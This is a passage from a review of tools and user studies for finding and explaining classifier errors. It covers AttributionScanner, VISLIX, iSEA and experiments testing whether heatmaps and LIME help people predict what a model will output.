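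Xuan and colleagues tried the tool on a network that decides whether a celebrity in a photograph has grey hair. The dataset contained 202,599 photographs, and the network was 98 percent accurate. Two of the 50 groups showed a grey hair pattern, and the heatmaps confirmed that the network was using the hair. In other groups, it relied on the mouth or eyes but still usually gave the right answer. A search for high error rates would have missed these groups, as it would have missed the horses with copyright tags.

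The group with the lowest accuracy, 72 percent, was harder to interpret. Its synthesised picture contained only colourful patterns, and users had to open the heatmaps to see that the network was relying on the background. In another group, some people without grey hair had the label "grey hair".

Once a user marks whether a group relies on the right or wrong feature, the program estimates this for the other groups, based on how close they are on the map. Xuan and colleagues warn that this could fail when there are many classes, since huskies and penguins, for example, may be far apart on the map even when the network recognises both correctly.

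They then used the marked groups to repair the network. They added random noise to the parts of those photographs that the network had wrongly relied on, and retrained it. They did the same with a second network, which classified birds as land or water birds and had learned to rely on the background. The table gives the accuracy of both networks before and after retraining.

| Test photographs | Hair, before | Hair, after | Birds, before | Birds, after |
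|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98.0% | 98.1% | 85.7% | 90.4% |
| Noise on parts that shouldn't matter | 97.2% | 98.2% | 83.0% | 87.4% |
| Noise on the hair or bird | 97.6% | 96.0% | 82.8% | 77.9% |

After retraining, noise on the hair or bird did more damage than noise elsewhere, as it should. But the networks were retrained on photographs with noise in the wrong places, so the second row partly measures the effect of that training. The gain of 4.7 points on unaltered bird photographs is better evidence that the repair worked. A comparison in which the researchers added noise to randomly chosen groups would strengthen this evidence by showing how much the choice of groups mattered.

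Ten machine-learning experts who had not helped to build the tool used it in these two studies. Eight strongly agreed that it helped them to check a model, and all ten said they would like to use it again. Two were neutral or mildly negative about whether the synthesised pictures alone were enough to understand a group. The experts already knew that the bird network probably relied on backgrounds, and Xuan and colleagues asked them to proceed as if they did not know. Their success on the birds is therefore weak evidence that someone could use the tool to find an unexpected fault.

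The tool assumes a convolutional network that ends in a fully connected layer. Users can replace Grad-CAM with another heatmap method, but the tool still needs a grid of features to average. A vision transformer has a list of numbers for each patch, so adapting the tool looks possible, but the studies tested only convolutional networks.

### Written explanations and typed searches

Object detection needs a different kind of row because a detector may find only eight of the ten cars in one street photograph. *VISLIX* gives each error its own row. It crops the photograph once to the object and once to an area twice as large, then uses BLIP-2, a network that handles images and text, to turn both crops into embeddings. The larger crop shows the object's surroundings, which can change how it looks, as when three barrels sit in a motorcycle sidecar. The program joins the two embeddings and groups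 the errors.

It then writes an explanation for each error. LLaVA, a vision-language model, answers fixed questions about the weather, the lighting and anything blocking the object. GPT-3.5 takes the answers, generates up to ten more questions and suggests a cause. Finally, it summarises the explanations for the whole group in a few sentences. Users can edit these, select a region of the map to make a new group, or type a description and search for matching errors.

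Neither language model has access to the detector's internals. They receive a picture and the information that an error occurred, so the explanation is an informed guess. The method therefore doesn't depend on the type of detector, but it also doesn't show what caused the detector's output, as attributions were supposed to do.

Six driver-assistance experts, none of whom had built the tool, used it for half an hour. They agreed that an explanation was correct in 65 percent of cases, disagreed in 14 percent and were neutral in the rest. According to one explanation, a dog detector had mistaken towels and pillows for parts of a dog. More likely, the detector had found only part of a real dog among the towels and pillows. Two experts found the explanations superficial.

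An expert who wanted to know whether snow caused problems for a car detector typed "Car in the snow weather". The search led to a group with five false alarms and eight missed cars, for which the tool counted only three correct detections. That gave a precision of 0.38 and a recall of 0.27, compared with a recall of about 0.78 over all the photographs. The recall figure for snow is probably too low, because the tool counts only those correct detections that resemble the errors.

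The tool helped improve a person detector. Three experts chose eight groups of errors, including images of people with horses, a group the program had missed. The researchers briefly retrained the detector on training photographs resembling these groups. Its score on a standard measure of detection accuracy rose from 75.4 to about 78.5, whether they found the photographs by embedding or by written description. The same amount of extra training on the original data lowered the score to 72.7. Extra training alone therefore doesn't explain the gain, but other hard examples might have worked equally well.

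The VISLIX paper also adapts the tool to the bird photographs and compares it with AttributionScanner. AttributionScanner found seven groups on which the network was less than 70 percent accurate, and VISLIX found five, with little overlap. Six of AttributionScanner's groups were land birds on water backgrounds, with many species mixed together. VISLIX's groups were more often particular species, such as mallards that the network had classified as land birds. It also found a group of towhees, which are land birds, with the label "water bird". The difference makes sense because AttributionScanner describes the part of the picture that the network used, while VISLIX describes the bird and its surroundings, whether or not the network used them.

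VISLIX is slow to prepare. Explaining 2,874 errors by the person detector took about 14.5 hours on an older graphics card, or 18 seconds each.

### Rules for text

iSEA gives up clustering altogether. It looks for words, phrases and properties such as document length that go with a high error rate, and presents each as a rule. A shallow random forest first reduces the vocabulary to fewer than 500 candidates. The program then tests single candidates and combinations, with at most two conditions per rule so that people can understand it.

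The rules leave out some groups. A group must contain at least 5 percent of the documents, so an automatic search of SUBPLEX's 12,284 tweets would miss the 50 that contain "woman", although a user could type that rule in. The program also ignores rules about missing words because Yuan and colleagues found them hard to interpret. This makes sense for most words, but some errors occur because something is absent, as with the X-rays of collapsed lungs without a drain.

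SUBPLEX uses attributions to define the groups, while iSEA gives them the smaller role of helping the user check whether a word in a rule contributed to the errors. For each word, iSEA counts the documents in the group where its SHAP value is positive and those where it is negative, and shows the counts as one bar upwards and another downwards. This keeps the positive and negative attributions of a word like "good" separate, whereas they can cancel out in SUBPLEX's bars. It also stops documents without the word from diluting the result. However, the user no longer sees how large the effects are, and iSEA counts only the three strongest words in each document.

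In one example, an imaginary developer trains a model on government documents to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The model's accuracy is 80 percent on similar documents but 72 percent on travel writing. The word most strongly linked to errors is "island", which occurs in only 15 training examples. Reading the sentences suggests that the model lacks some geographic knowledge. But one of the errors involves financial institutions, and "financial" appears more than 1,000 times in the training data, so rare words can't explain every error.

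Three language-processing engineers used iSEA for 45 minutes each and spent most of that time reading documents. Two noticed probable labelling errors. Two liked the scatterplot but were unsure how they would use it, much like the data scientists who had tried SUBPLEX. iSEA works only for classification, and its rules ignore word order. To show why word order matters, Yuan and colleagues point out that "This is not her best work" shares much of its vocabulary with a sentence praising her best work as "not to be missed".

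The iSEA paper also compares iSEA with two tools that large companies had released. Google's Language Interpretability Tool lets a user pick an example and find similar ones, but the user has to read them to find out what they have in common. Microsoft's Responsible AI widgets support error analysis by subgroup in a general dashboard, which in 2022 had no special features for text. Such a dashboard can handle many kinds of data if someone supplies a table, but producing it is the hard part for text and images. Both products may have changed since.

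None of these tools handles recordings. A tool for speech could show average attributions for words and error rates for groups of speakers, drawing on the studies by Pastor and colleagues and Koudounas and colleagues. AttributionScanner's weighted average should also work on a convolutional network that reads spectrograms, since these have a grid of cells too. The display would need more thought, because people can look over 20 photographs in a few seconds, but listening to 20 ten-second recordings takes more than three minutes. Few users could recognise a sound from a synthesised spectrogram.

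### Testing the same explanations on tables and text

Asking people to predict what a model will do is a more direct test of whether an explanation has improved their understanding than asking experts for their opinions, which don't show this. Hase and Bansal (2020) ran this test with both tabular data and text in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. The tabular model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the text model classified extracts from film reviews as favourable or not.

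The participants were 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. In one version of the test, they studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted again. In the other version, they saw a case and the model's output, and predicted the output after a few words or values changed, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one. Half of the model's outputs were wrong, so participants could not succeed just by solving the task themselves.

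Without explanations, participants correctly predicted 70.7 percent of the model outputs for the tabular data and 62.7 percent for the reviews. The next table shows the change, in percentage points, after they saw explanations.

| Explanation | Tabular data | Text |
|---|---|---|
| LIME (weights for five features) | +11.3 | +1.0 |
| Anchor (a rule that nearly always leads to the same output) | +5.0 | +1.7 |
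| Prototype (the most similar known case) | +1.7 | +3.7 |
| Decision boundary (small edits that change the output) | +5.3 | −1.9 |
| All four combined | +0.3 | +3.8 |

Only LIME on tabular data had a statistically significant effect, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2 to 20 points. For text, LIME's interval was about −9 to +11 points.

The data can't establish that LIME works on tables but fails on text. The two effects differ by about 10 points, with a margin of error of about 13 if the results are independent. Even if no explanation had any effect, there would be about a 13 percent chance that at least one of the ten comparisons would show an effect as strong as LIME's on tables. Practice may also account for some of the improvement, because everyone first made their predictions without explanations.

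A difference between tabular data and text would not be surprising, though. Someone who learns from one explanation that education raised the predicted income can apply this to the next person, who also has an entry for education, but someone who learns that "bittersweet" made a review look favourable may never see the word again. In one review, LIME gave five words weights of less than 0.04 each, with a starting value of 0.91. The output flipped when three of those words changed, which nobody could have predicted from such small weights.

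Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. The combined explanations received some of the highest ratings but had no clear effect on accuracy. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people did better with explanations they had rated highly, which is a reason for caution about the favourable interviews.

### When heatmaps help

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar test of image heatmaps with 1,150 people online. Different people saw different kinds of explanation, so practice could not favour one kind. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the network's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images without heatmaps.

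There were three tasks. One network told huskies from wolves using the background, such as snow or grass. Another distinguished two families of plants by their leaves, which look much the same in outline. A third often confused kit foxes with red foxes. These are the shares of the network's answers that participants predicted correctly in the last round:

| Task | No heatmap | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
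|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 62.9% | 84.1% | 78.0% |
| Leaves | 78.6% | 82.4% | 86.3% |
| Kit fox or red fox | 58.8% | 54.1% | 61.4% |

Over all three rounds, both methods helped significantly with the huskies, and SmoothGrad also helped with the leaves. None of the six methods in the study helped with the foxes.

Colin and colleagues suggest that a heatmap shows people where the network found its evidence but not what it found there. The location is enough when a network relies on the snow in the background instead of the animal. When it relies on a fox's ear, people also need to know whether it responds to a pointed ear or a wide one. Consistent with this, the highlighted parts of the two fox species looked very similar, and heatmaps were generally less useful when the highlighted parts looked alike. The explanation is plausible but needs more testing, because there were only three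 tasks.

The result is consistent with AttributionScanner's successes. AttributionScanner uses Grad-CAM, which gave the largest improvement on the huskies, where the fault involved the background, and the bird network had the same kind of fault. The synthesised pictures are meant to also show what the network found, but nobody in these studies tested whether they help people predict its answers.

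In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) showed 320 people photographs, each with a network's label and confidence, and asked whether the label was right. A third of the labels were right, a third were ordinary mistakes, and a third were mistakes that the researchers had caused by making tiny changes to the image.

| Extra information | Everyday objects and animals | Dog breeds |
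|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap of the main object, made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| The three most similar training photographs of the predicted class | 76.1% | 57.2% |

For everyday images, similar photographs helped people judge the network's labels more than heatmaps did. If the network has labelled a bee-eater "lorikeet", three photographs of lorikeets make the mistake obvious, while a heatmap just highlights the bird. For dog breeds, extremal perturbation and similar photographs both made people significantly worse at judging labels, mostly because people accepted wrong labels for the altered images.

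Heatmaps did better when Nguyen and colleagues left out the altered images and weighted the rest by how often they occur. On everyday images, people with heatmaps were 6 to 8 points more accurate than a rule that accepted every label above a set confidence level. People who saw only the label and the confidence beat the rule by 4 points. But heatmaps made without the classifier also helped, so some of the benefit may come from drawing attention to the main object rather than from helping people understand the network.

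The researchers also considered SHAP, a standard choice for tabular data, but dropped it after a pilot because its heatmaps were too noisy for people to use.

### Opinions and experiments

The newest studies often test whether people can recognise an explanation, which is easier than testing whether they understand the model. In *FaCT* (2025), participants rate 46 collections of images by how clearly each represents a single concept. In the user study for *ConEx* (2026), participants match a highlighted concept to one of five candidates and name the concepts they recognise. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), participants classify an image from only the part that a heatmap highlights. These tests matter for columns without names, because a user can't do much with a concept that everyone describes differently. But people can agree that a concept represents "stripes" even if stripes had no effect on the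 model's output.

There may also be no single explanation to understand. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, trained several networks to predict how people would rate an image's authenticity. The networks predicted the ratings well, but their heatmaps did not reliably identify the cues behind people's judgments. A user could understand one network's heatmap perfectly and still be wrong about why people gave those ratings.

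The evidence for the complete tools comes from 19 experts, most of whom liked them. The experts had at most about an hour with each tool, and nobody compared them with similar experts using an ordinary notebook. The controlled experiments are larger, but most participants were not developers, and they saw explanations of single examples for a few minutes. A developer can also learn things that these experiments don't measure, such as that the training data has only 15 examples with "island" or that some towhees have the wrong label.

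Johnson and colleagues' study of slices comes closer to testing a complete tool because it used groups of images. Even the best method's groups sometimes misled people. The retraining results are more encouraging, since the bird classifier and the person detector both improved after people chose which groups to work on.

A fair test would use models with known faults, such as a reliance on a copyright tag, a background hum or a leaked column. Half the developers would get the grouping tool, and half would get the same examples sorted by error in a notebook. The researchers would record how many faults each half found, how long it took, and how many of the reported faults were not real. Running the test on tables, images and speech would show whether the tools are less useful when the data has no named columns.
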